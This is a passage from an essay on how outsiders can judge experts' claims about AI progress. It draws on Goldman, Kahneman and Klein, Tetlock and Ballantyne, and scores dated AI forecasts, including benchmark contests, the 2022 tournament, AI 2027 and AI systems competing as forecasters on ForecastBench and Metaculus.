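The gap affects how far METR's estimate applies, because AECI focuses on verifiable tasks. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In that case, Anthropic's pace on messy work may have risen by much less than 1.9 times. But METR also saw evidence that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Repeated tests on open-ended work would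 help settle this, but they are slow and expensive because people have to grade most of that work by hand.

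## How an outsider can judge a claimed expert

Readers of METR's report on Anthropic have to trust METR's account of documents that the readers can't see. Most disputes about AI put an outsider in a similar position. Two people with doctorates and years of experience can disagree about whether progress is accelerating or has stalled, and their reasons involve details that take years to learn.

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a modern version of the problem, in which two experts disagree and a novice has to decide which to believe. Novices have no opinions on the subject, or none they would rely on, so they can't test the experts' views against their own.

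Goldman compares novices to jurors who hear two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The jurors didn't see the crime, but they can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman discusses five similar checks on experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track record.

### Arguments, agreement and credentials

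Novices can rarely judge an expert's arguments directly. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if novices can tell too. For example, most people can't tell whether METR now uses the right penalty when it fits its curves, but they can tell that METR found a mistake in that penalty and published a correction.

Novices can compare experts by watching them debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. But quick, smooth answers may come from practice at debating or, for a witness in court, from coaching. An expert may also ignore an objection because it is too weak to be worth a reply.

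Agreement among experts seems safer, but its value depends on how each of them reached their view. Goldman shows this with the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 2. A second endorsement may add a lot or nothing:

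| How the second expert decides | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance of agreeing if it is false | Combined likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies the first expert | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| Follows the first expert 70% of the time, whatever the truth | 70% | 70% | 2 |
| Checks the first expert's reasons and catches some errors | 90% | 60% | 3 |
| Investigates independently | 80% | 40% | 4 |

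A guru with a thousand obedient followers provides no more evidence than the guru alone, and a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group who follow one another. If ten newsletters announce that Anthropic's pace has doubled because METR announced it, they count as one source.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. A university awards a degree when students have mastered the methods and accepted the basic facts that its staff consider important, so the degree is only as reliable as the field. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found the expertise of mental health professionals very doubtful despite their qualifications. In AI, credentials are also limited because a doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone can study or build models, but not that they can predict how fast models will improve.

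### Interests and track records

An expert's interests are often easier to discover than the quality of their reasoning. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of that gap may exist because companies chose to fund studies of drugs they already expected to do well, but a reader who knew nothing else would still have good reason to trust the nonprofit studies more.

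A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot, and consulting another member of the field won't correct it. Goldman suggests that researchers who compete with other fields for funding may habitually exaggerate how strong their evidence is. People who measure AI progress, at nonprofits as well as companies, would probably attract less money and attention if progress stopped.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of expertise. Novices can't mark answers to questions that only experts understand, but Goldman argues that they can sometimes check those answers later. In 2001, it took an astronomer to know whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. By checking enough predictions like this, a novice can identify an expert without learning the field.

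A correct answer is more impressive when there were many possible wrong ones. "AI will keep improving" has a good chance of being right by luck. Predicting the best model's ECI score to within a few points is much harder.

Track records mislead when people hear only about the successes. If 1,000 commentators answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about 31 will get all five right, and those 31 will be the ones who publicize their results. A bigger practical problem is that most experts have no record anyone can check. Goldman offers a partial solution, which is that once novices have verified a few experts, they can extend some trust to the people those experts trained or recommend.

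### When experience produces skill

Even if an expert has no track record, an outsider can ask whether the expert has had any chance to become good at this kind of judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when to trust professional intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

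"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes skilled intuition as a kind of recognition, in which a cue in the situation reminds an expert of a pattern stored in memory. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with fast and clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can detect a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because infants who are falling ill show fairly regular signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. Traders have no such cues for picking individual shares, because the price already reflects any useful public information.

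An outsider can't tell from an expert's confidence whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel sure when their evidence fits together, even if it is weak or redundant. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. They describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

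The same person can also be skilled at one task and not at another that looks similar, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging unpaid invoices and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. People who work on AI make judgments of very different kinds:

| Judgment | How regular is the environment? | How soon does feedback arrive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
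| Whether a training run has gone wrong | Fairly regular | Hours or days |
| Whether a model can do a particular job | Fairly regular | Minutes to days |
| How much time AI saves on one's own work | Varies with the task | Usually never, because nobody repeats the task without AI |
| The best score on a benchmark in six months | Regular while the trend lasts | Six months |
| What AI will do to the economy in ten years | Unknown | Ten years |

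A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs may well have good intuitions about them, but nobody can have developed such intuitions about ten-year forecasts for large language models, which have existed for less than ten years. The third row describes the position of the developers in METR's 2025 trial.

These conditions apply to intuition, not to forecasts calculated from data. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared professional judgment with statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. Formulas have the advantage when cues are weak, because they use the cues consistently. So an outsider who extends a published trend may predict next year's benchmark scores better than an experienced researcher with a hunch.

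### Tetlock's test of political experts

The largest early test of expert forecasts began in the 1980s. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, so he decided to collect predictions he could check and wait to see who was right (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* that Tetlock recruited 284 people whose professions included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. He asked them about regions and subjects both inside and outside their expertise, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the questions usually had three possible outcomes. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.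 Each expert rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10.

The experts Tetlock studied did little or no better than well-informed non-experts, and neither group did well against simple statistical rules. They often did worse than if they had treated all three outcomes as equally likely. Harford repeats the popular summary that the experts were barely better than "dart-throwing chimps", and Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, points out that other people were even worse. Both descriptions can be true, because Tetlock compared the experts with uninformed people as well as informed ones. Some knowledge helped, but knowledge beyond a fairly low level added little.

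The experts' style of thinking made more difference. Tetlock called people who draw on many ideas foxes, and people who interpret everything through one favourite theory hedgehogs. The foxes were usually more accurate, though they didn't beat the simple rules either. Tetlock also argued that hedgehogs make better television, because two foxes in a debate would mostly agree that things are complicated. If so, the AI commentators the public hears most often may be less accurate than their less prominent colleagues.

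One objection to using this study against experts in general is that its questions were very hard and far from most experts' daily work. A specialist on Russia may be excellent at explaining how its ministries work but unable to predict its next leader. Kahneman and Klein go further and call long-term political forecasting impossible because large historical developments are too complex.

The objection works as a defense of expertise on other matters, but not of the forecasts. Tetlock's participants commented on trends for a living, so prediction can't have been completely foreign to their work. "Impossible" also seems too strong, because Tetlock's later research on superforecasters suggested that forecasting talent can be found and developed, as he says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*. He describes the main finding of the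 earlier study as serious overconfidence.

An AI researcher's deep understanding of today's models is weak evidence that their ten-year forecast will be right, and a poor forecast wouldn't show that they misunderstand those models.

### Experts outside their own field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) discusses experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack the evidence or the skills to interpret it. Its best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found it didn't have these effects.

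Most trespassing is less obvious, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions. Whether AI will greatly increase economic growth by 2030, for example, depends on what the models will be able to do, how quickly companies adopt new technology, and which jobs become bottlenecks. An engineer who predicts mass unemployment from rising benchmark scores alone is trespassing on economics, and an economist who concludes from flat productivity figures that the models have stopped improving is trespassing on computer science.

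Even measuring the pace of AI progress partly requires expertise from more than one field. The ECI uses mathematics from educational testing, so a specialist in school exams might understand better than an AI researcher whether a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

Experts who trespass on another field can defend themselves by arguing that the field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the matter, or that their skills carry over. Ballantyne thinks each defence rarely works. The third is probably the most common, but research on learning gives little support to the idea that skills transfer easily between distant subjects. In one experiment, schoolchildren doing ordinary maths problems were also asked how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three quarters gave a number, although the question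 didn't contain the information needed to answer it. An engineer who extends an exponential curve from test scores to national income may be making a more sophisticated version of the same mistake, by applying a familiar method to a problem it doesn't fit.

The economist Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, objects that Ballantyne is telling people to stay in their lane, and asks who gets to define the boundaries. That is a good question to ask about AI forecasting, because no profession has yet earned the right to exclude others from it. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognised, as long as the trespasser also has a good sense of how and to whom to defer.

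Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require some trespassing on other fields, and he recommends doing it with a colleague from the field in question. Experts can also avoid trespassing by making conditional claims. An economist who says "if AI can do most office work by 2030, wages will fall" is using only economics, and can leave the forecast about AI to someone else.

### The problem with insiders

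Staff at AI companies are within their field when they discuss how fast their own models are improving. They have the best access to the evidence but also the largest financial stake in what people believe. Listeners tend to consider only one of these facts, either dismissing the staff because they are selling something or believing them because they have seen the evidence.

"They are selling" gives a reason to discount what insiders say, but not to believe the opposite. An invented example shows the size of the discount. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that progress is accelerating or not, then hears one of these statements:

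| Statement | Chance of hearing it if progress is accelerating | Chance if it is not | Reader's new probability of acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider says progress is accelerating | 95% | 70% | 58% |
| Insider says it is not | 5% | 30% | 14% |
| Outsider with less access but no stake says it is accelerating | 80% | 40% | 67% |

A claim that serves an insider's own interests is weak evidence, because the insider would probably have made it whether or not it was true. Admissions against the insider's interests, such as Anthropic's warning about its own figures for code output, are much stronger evidence.

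It isn't always obvious which way an interest will bias a claim. Anthropic, for example, had an incentive to understate its progress in its August risk report. Critics have interests too, and a writer whose subscribers pay to read that AI is a bubble would lose money by changing their mind. People who expect fast progress are also presumably more likely to join an AI company, so its staff can be sincere and still be a biased sample.

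Insiders' access is a good reason to trust them about things they can see, such as the test scores of an unreleased model, but not about things they can't, such as how much work they would have done without AI or what AI will be able to do in 2030.

The advantage of access also ends when the company releases the model. An insider who knows that the next model is much better should be able to predict roughly how it will score, and outsiders can check that prediction soon after the release. A company that keeps hinting at astonishing internal results but never gives a number and a date provides outsiders with very little evidence to judge by.

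Outsiders who are given access to a company can check its claims without waiting. METR's visit to Anthropic is therefore much better evidence than the polls of Anthropic's staff, even with the redactions.

### Defer to the experts or judge for yourself?

Some outsiders examine the evidence themselves and reach a different conclusion from the experts. In 2017, Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, gave opposite advice about what to do in that case.

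Gregory Lewis argues that people should give their own opinion no more weight than an equally reliable person's, and should usually give experts' opinions much more weight than their own. He imagines Adam and Beatrice, who know the same facts and are equally good judges. Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. A stranger who knew only this would say 60%. Adam and Beatrice have no better reason than the stranger to favour either view, so they should say 60% as well.

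If people's errors are independent, the error of a group's average guess shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so the average of 100 guesses is typically ten times closer to the truth than a single guess. His practical rule is to find the right group of experts and believe what they agree on. If they disagree, no answer deserves much confidence. Someone who thinks the experts are biased still has to explain why their own judgment would be better.

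Yudkowsky replied that people should use everything they know, including what they know about how particular experts work. He agreed that an amateur should doubt their ability to outguess the stock market, where anyone who spots a mistake can profit from it. But many institutions don't reward people for being right. His main example was the Bank of Japan. He believed that its monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars, and that he could see this without being an economist.

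He also thinks that strict modesty leads to absurd results. Most of those who have believed they were far more intelligent than any human were psychiatric patients. A superintelligent machine that followed strict modesty would have to conclude that it is probably a psychiatric patient too, and ignore its detailed knowledge of how engineers built it.

Gregory Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree most about whether people can tell in advance when they will beat the experts. Lewis thinks that even good contrarians, like venture capitalists, have some big successes but are wrong more often than right. Yudkowsky hasn't seen modest people do any better than others. Neither offers a systematic count. Yudkowsky's Bank of Japan example may also be a poor one, since *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, a later critique of his book, argues that he got it wrong.

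Yudkowsky does defer to individuals who have earned it. He once spent two months writing a lesson plan, although his colleague Anna Salamon, who had heard all his reasons, thought he should improvise a lesson and test it immediately. The lesson failed, and he has been reluctant to overrule her since.

For forecasts about AI many years ahead, Gregory Lewis's rule seems safer. An outsider has no better feedback than the experts and knows less, and because the experts disagree, an outsider following the rule should have very little confidence in any answer. The rule is less useful when nobody knows which experts to ask. Lewis raises this difficulty himself by asking whether much more powerful explosives were possible in the early 1940s. Explosives experts would probably have said no, while the physicists working in secret on the atomic bomb would have said yes. AI insiders may now be in the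 physicists' position, or may wrongly believe they are.

An outsider can check whether models have improved over the past year, because benchmark scores are public. Someone who has looked at the scores doesn't need to defer to a famous scientist who says that progress has stopped, and can ask which scores the scientist has in mind.

### A checklist for one invented expert

Suppose Martin Hale trains models at a large AI company and owns shares in it. He tells an interviewer that the company's models are improving twice as fast as they were a year ago, and that AI will do most office work by 2029.

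| Question | "Twice as fast as a year ago" | "Most office work by 2029" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this Hale's field? | Yes, apart from the problem of measuring pace | Only the part about what models can do |
| Has Hale had fast, clear feedback? | Yes, from internal test scores | No |
| What does Hale gain if people believe it? | A higher share price | A higher share price |
| Has anyone without a stake checked it? | An evaluator saw some of the data and broadly agreed | Nobody can yet |
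| Do independent experts agree? | Public benchmarks show a smaller speed-up | Economists are divided |
| Has Hale made dated forecasts before? | Three about benchmark scores, two of them correct | None |

An outsider could reasonably believe that the company's pace has risen but doubt that it has quite doubled. Hale's forecast about office work deserves little more weight than any well-informed person's. An outsider could usefully ask Hale which office tasks the company's models can't do now but will be able to do by next December, and write down the answer.

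## Forecasts of AI progress checked against outcomes

Hale is a made-up example, but many real people have written dated forecasts of AI progress, and enough of those dates have passed to score the forecasts.

### The mathematics forecast of 2021

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best AI score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) gives the forecasts and results for the first year:

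| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. It passed 50% in 2022, when Google published a new result on that year's cutoff date for the contest. If Google had published a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate, although the forecasters' understanding of AI progress would have been the same.

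Carelessness doesn't explain the miss. Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety thought there was only about a one-in-four chance that the score in 2026 would be higher than the one actually reached in June 2022.

MATH was so new that there was hardly any trend to extend. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On one, LAMBADA, the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who checked a few such cases might still have guessed about 13% for MATH, but would have given a big jump a much higher probability.

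### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared superforecasters with specialists. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, which the organisers reviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

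Both groups had considered the AI results that occurred unlikely:

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
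| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the four results were independent. But better language models raised all of these scores at once, so the evidence is much weaker, perhaps not much stronger than a single result would provide.

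The experts didn't do well either. Their 8.6% forecast on the Olympiad question has a Brier score of 0.84, compared with 0.95 for the superforecasters' 2.3% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or roughly the third percentile.

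The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But it didn't beat trend extrapolation, and there was only weak evidence that it beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions, so their success doesn't show that they would have predicted the jump on MATH.

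The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risks to trust, but the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were close to zero. So far, the results of the tournament's best forecasters don't support either people who think AI is likely to cause a catastrophe this century or people who dismiss the risk.

### Why a faster forecast isn't always a better one

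A forecast can be too high as well as too low, so these misses don't show that whoever predicts the fastest progress is probably right. A contestant in 2021 who had predicted 90% on MATH for June 2022 would have been off by 39.7 points, slightly more than the contestants who predicted 12.7%.

The same tournament participants were much too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes. The superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

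In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. As a result, the AI experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, while the climate experts were more wrong. The AI experts may have seen something the superforecasters missed, but the results would look much the same if specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology and AI happened to be the field where optimistic forecasts were closer to the outcome.

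Forecasts for 2025 were much closer on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people, most of whom it had reached through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this was an unusually bullish group. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

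| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
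| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, too low on two others and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Some of them had an advantage on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced much higher scores for its o3 model while the survey was starting.

People who expected such machines by 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did. The more cautious group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even the first group predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn, and it greatly overestimated public concern about technology. A forecaster can therefore expect too little change in one part of AI and too much in another, and a good record on benchmarks is only weak evidence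 of skill at predicting AI's effects.

### A forecaster who corrected herself after a few weeks

Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421. In January 2026, before joining METR, she predicted that the best model's 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because recent growth might have been faster.

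Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra quickly published a correction, *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She considered the 12-hour estimate very noisy, so she also looked at the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

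Cotra's correction makes her a more credible forecaster, because many people would have waited until the end of the year or stopped mentioning the prediction. But her new forecast may be impossible to score, because 100 hours is far above the 16 hours that METR's current tasks can reliably measure.

In January, Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, AI should manage about five of the ten (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). She reviewed these forecasts in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

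Two had clearly happened. AI systems had solved the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and Claude had finished a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old might. Three others were arguable:

- **Organising a child's birthday party.** AI seemed able to do each part of the job, but Cotra knew of no documented case of it doing the whole thing.
- **Making a simple story game from a one-paragraph request.** People were selling games advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but had probably given the AI more help than that.
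- **Writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal.** AI had found proofs good enough, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper.

By mid-August, AI had reached between two and five of the milestones, depending on how strictly they are counted. Progress seems to have been roughly as fast as Cotra expected or slower under the stricter count, but under the generous one AI had already reached the total she expected for December. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding. Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

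### Scoring a whole scenario

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI gradually takes over AI research. It is detailed enough to compare with events as they happen. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the group estimated that real progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the speed, a year of the scenario's events would take 16 months.

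The group thinks its description of early 2026, under the heading "Coding Automation", was very accurate. Its predictions for the middle of 2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and makes getting computing power for them a high priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. The group also greatly overestimated public attention to AI.

The scenario was too fast but roughly on course, which is a respectable result given that so many other forecasts were too slow. But the group graded its own work, and says the result depends on which measures it includes and how it combines them. It also dropped some predictions for 2025 from the comparison and has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began.

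The mathematical model behind the scenario gave a median date of December 2028 for an AI better than any human programmer. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, put his own median at 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

The group's latest forecasts are also harder to score because they describe what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible way to separate technology from politics, but if companies or governments deliberately slow development, the condition isn't met and the forecasts can't be judged right or wrong.

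### Company leaders, selective memory and vague wording

The leaders of AI companies make predictions constantly, and it is easy to find both hits and misses:

| Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, June 2025: systems that can work out new insights will probably arrive in 2026 | A hit, given the open mathematics problems that AI has solved this year |
| Elon Musk of xAI, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | A miss |
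| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Disputed |

Whether Amodei's prediction came true depends on whose code he meant, which he didn't specify. He later said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some other companies, but it was clearly false for the software industry as a whole. Musk's "smarter" and Altman's "insights" are also vague, although it is hard to find a reasonable definition of "smarter than any single human" that AI had met by the end of 2025.

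Three examples are too few to show how accurate company leaders are. Each leader has made many other predictions, and people tend to remember the ones that support what they already think, such as Altman's correct prediction if they admire him or Musk's wrong one if they are critical of the industry. A prediction worded with "probably" also can't be given a Brier score, because the word could mean 55% or 95%.

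A fair record has to include all of a source's predictions, listed before the results are known. The State of AI Report, an annual review by an investor, does this with its own predictions. Of its eight predictions about hardware, three were right, one was partly right and four were wrong, which it counts as 44% correct. In 2018, it predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this prediction wrong in 2019, but chips were central to American export controls by 2022.

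It was right to mark the prediction as a miss. Someone who predicts the same thing every year will be right if it ever happens, so a prediction without a deadline contains little information. Timing matters even more in a dispute about the pace of AI, since two people can agree about everything AI will eventually do and disagree only about when.

Another way to deal with vague wording is to name a judge in advance. One question in the 2022 tournament asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer should be easy to settle, but participants had to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

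### AI systems as forecasters

AI is also becoming good at forecasting. In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, compares these predictions with the trend on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark.

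ForecastBench tests AI systems every two weeks on 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data. Half the questions come from data series, such as share prices or counts of riots, and half from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The scores are Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty.

In 2024, the median forecast of a group from the general public ranked second in the table, behind only the superforecasters. By October 2025, it had fallen to 22nd. GPT-4.5, the best model, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better. Extending the trend suggested that AI would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

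AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, uses several language models, searches for current information and breaks each question into smaller ones. The p-value for the gap between it and the superforecasters was 0.41, meaning a gap that large would often appear by chance if the two were equally accurate. That doesn't prove they are equal, but a forecast like Cowen's, of one or two years, now looks far better than Silver's.

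An AI also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, on 5 September. According to the Hindustan Times, other AIs came second and fifth and humans came third and fourth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the contest covers only about four months.

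In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) revised a view he had published in 2025, that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He still thinks that was probably true then, but now finds AI forecasters increasingly hard to beat. He has a stake because he works with an AI forecasting company, but his earlier article makes it easy to see what changed his view.

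### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment rejected the claim of parity in *Not So Fast* (2026). The company sells superforecasters' predictions, which gives it a reason to reject the claim, but outsiders can check most of its objections.

Its main criticism is that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. The AI systems have also answered different questions, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

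Good Judgment also thinks that too many questions can be answered from a database. Its earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), quotes a participant in the LEAP panel, a recurring forecasting survey, who pointed out that if enough systems try, one will eventually beat the human score by luck.

The most serious objection is that AI systems may simply copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them a recent price for each market question, and Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts were significantly less accurate than the prices the forecasters had been shown. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

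Some of Dominus's results support Good Judgment. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50, the Institute's own basic models scored about 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price unchanged. But the superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some referred to them in their explanations. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest to showing a real improvement on the market, so copying the price alone doesn't explain why Cassi did as well as the superforecasters.

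A separate comparison by the forecasting website Metaculus avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots during the same season. The forecasters can see and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots can't see the forecasts or the discussion. Metaculus also picks the ten best bots using a different set of questions, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, so a bot can't join the team just by being lucky on the questions used in the comparison.

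For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. The results so far come from Metaculus and from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
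| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer season.

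Good Judgment had cited Metaculus's earlier results as evidence that human forecasters were well ahead of AI, but Metaculus's newer results remove most of that support. Good Judgment's point about long-range and unusual questions still stands, because these contests cover only a few months. The newer results also depend on selecting good bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer, so an ordinary AI forecaster can't be assumed to perform as well as the best ones.

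Some people had announced parity much earlier, based on tests in which AI had to predict events that had already happened. *AI Forecasting in 2026: What 11 Analyses Say* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, cautions against trusting those tests because a model may have seen the answer in its training data or in a search result with the wrong date.

### Can AI forecasters predict AI?

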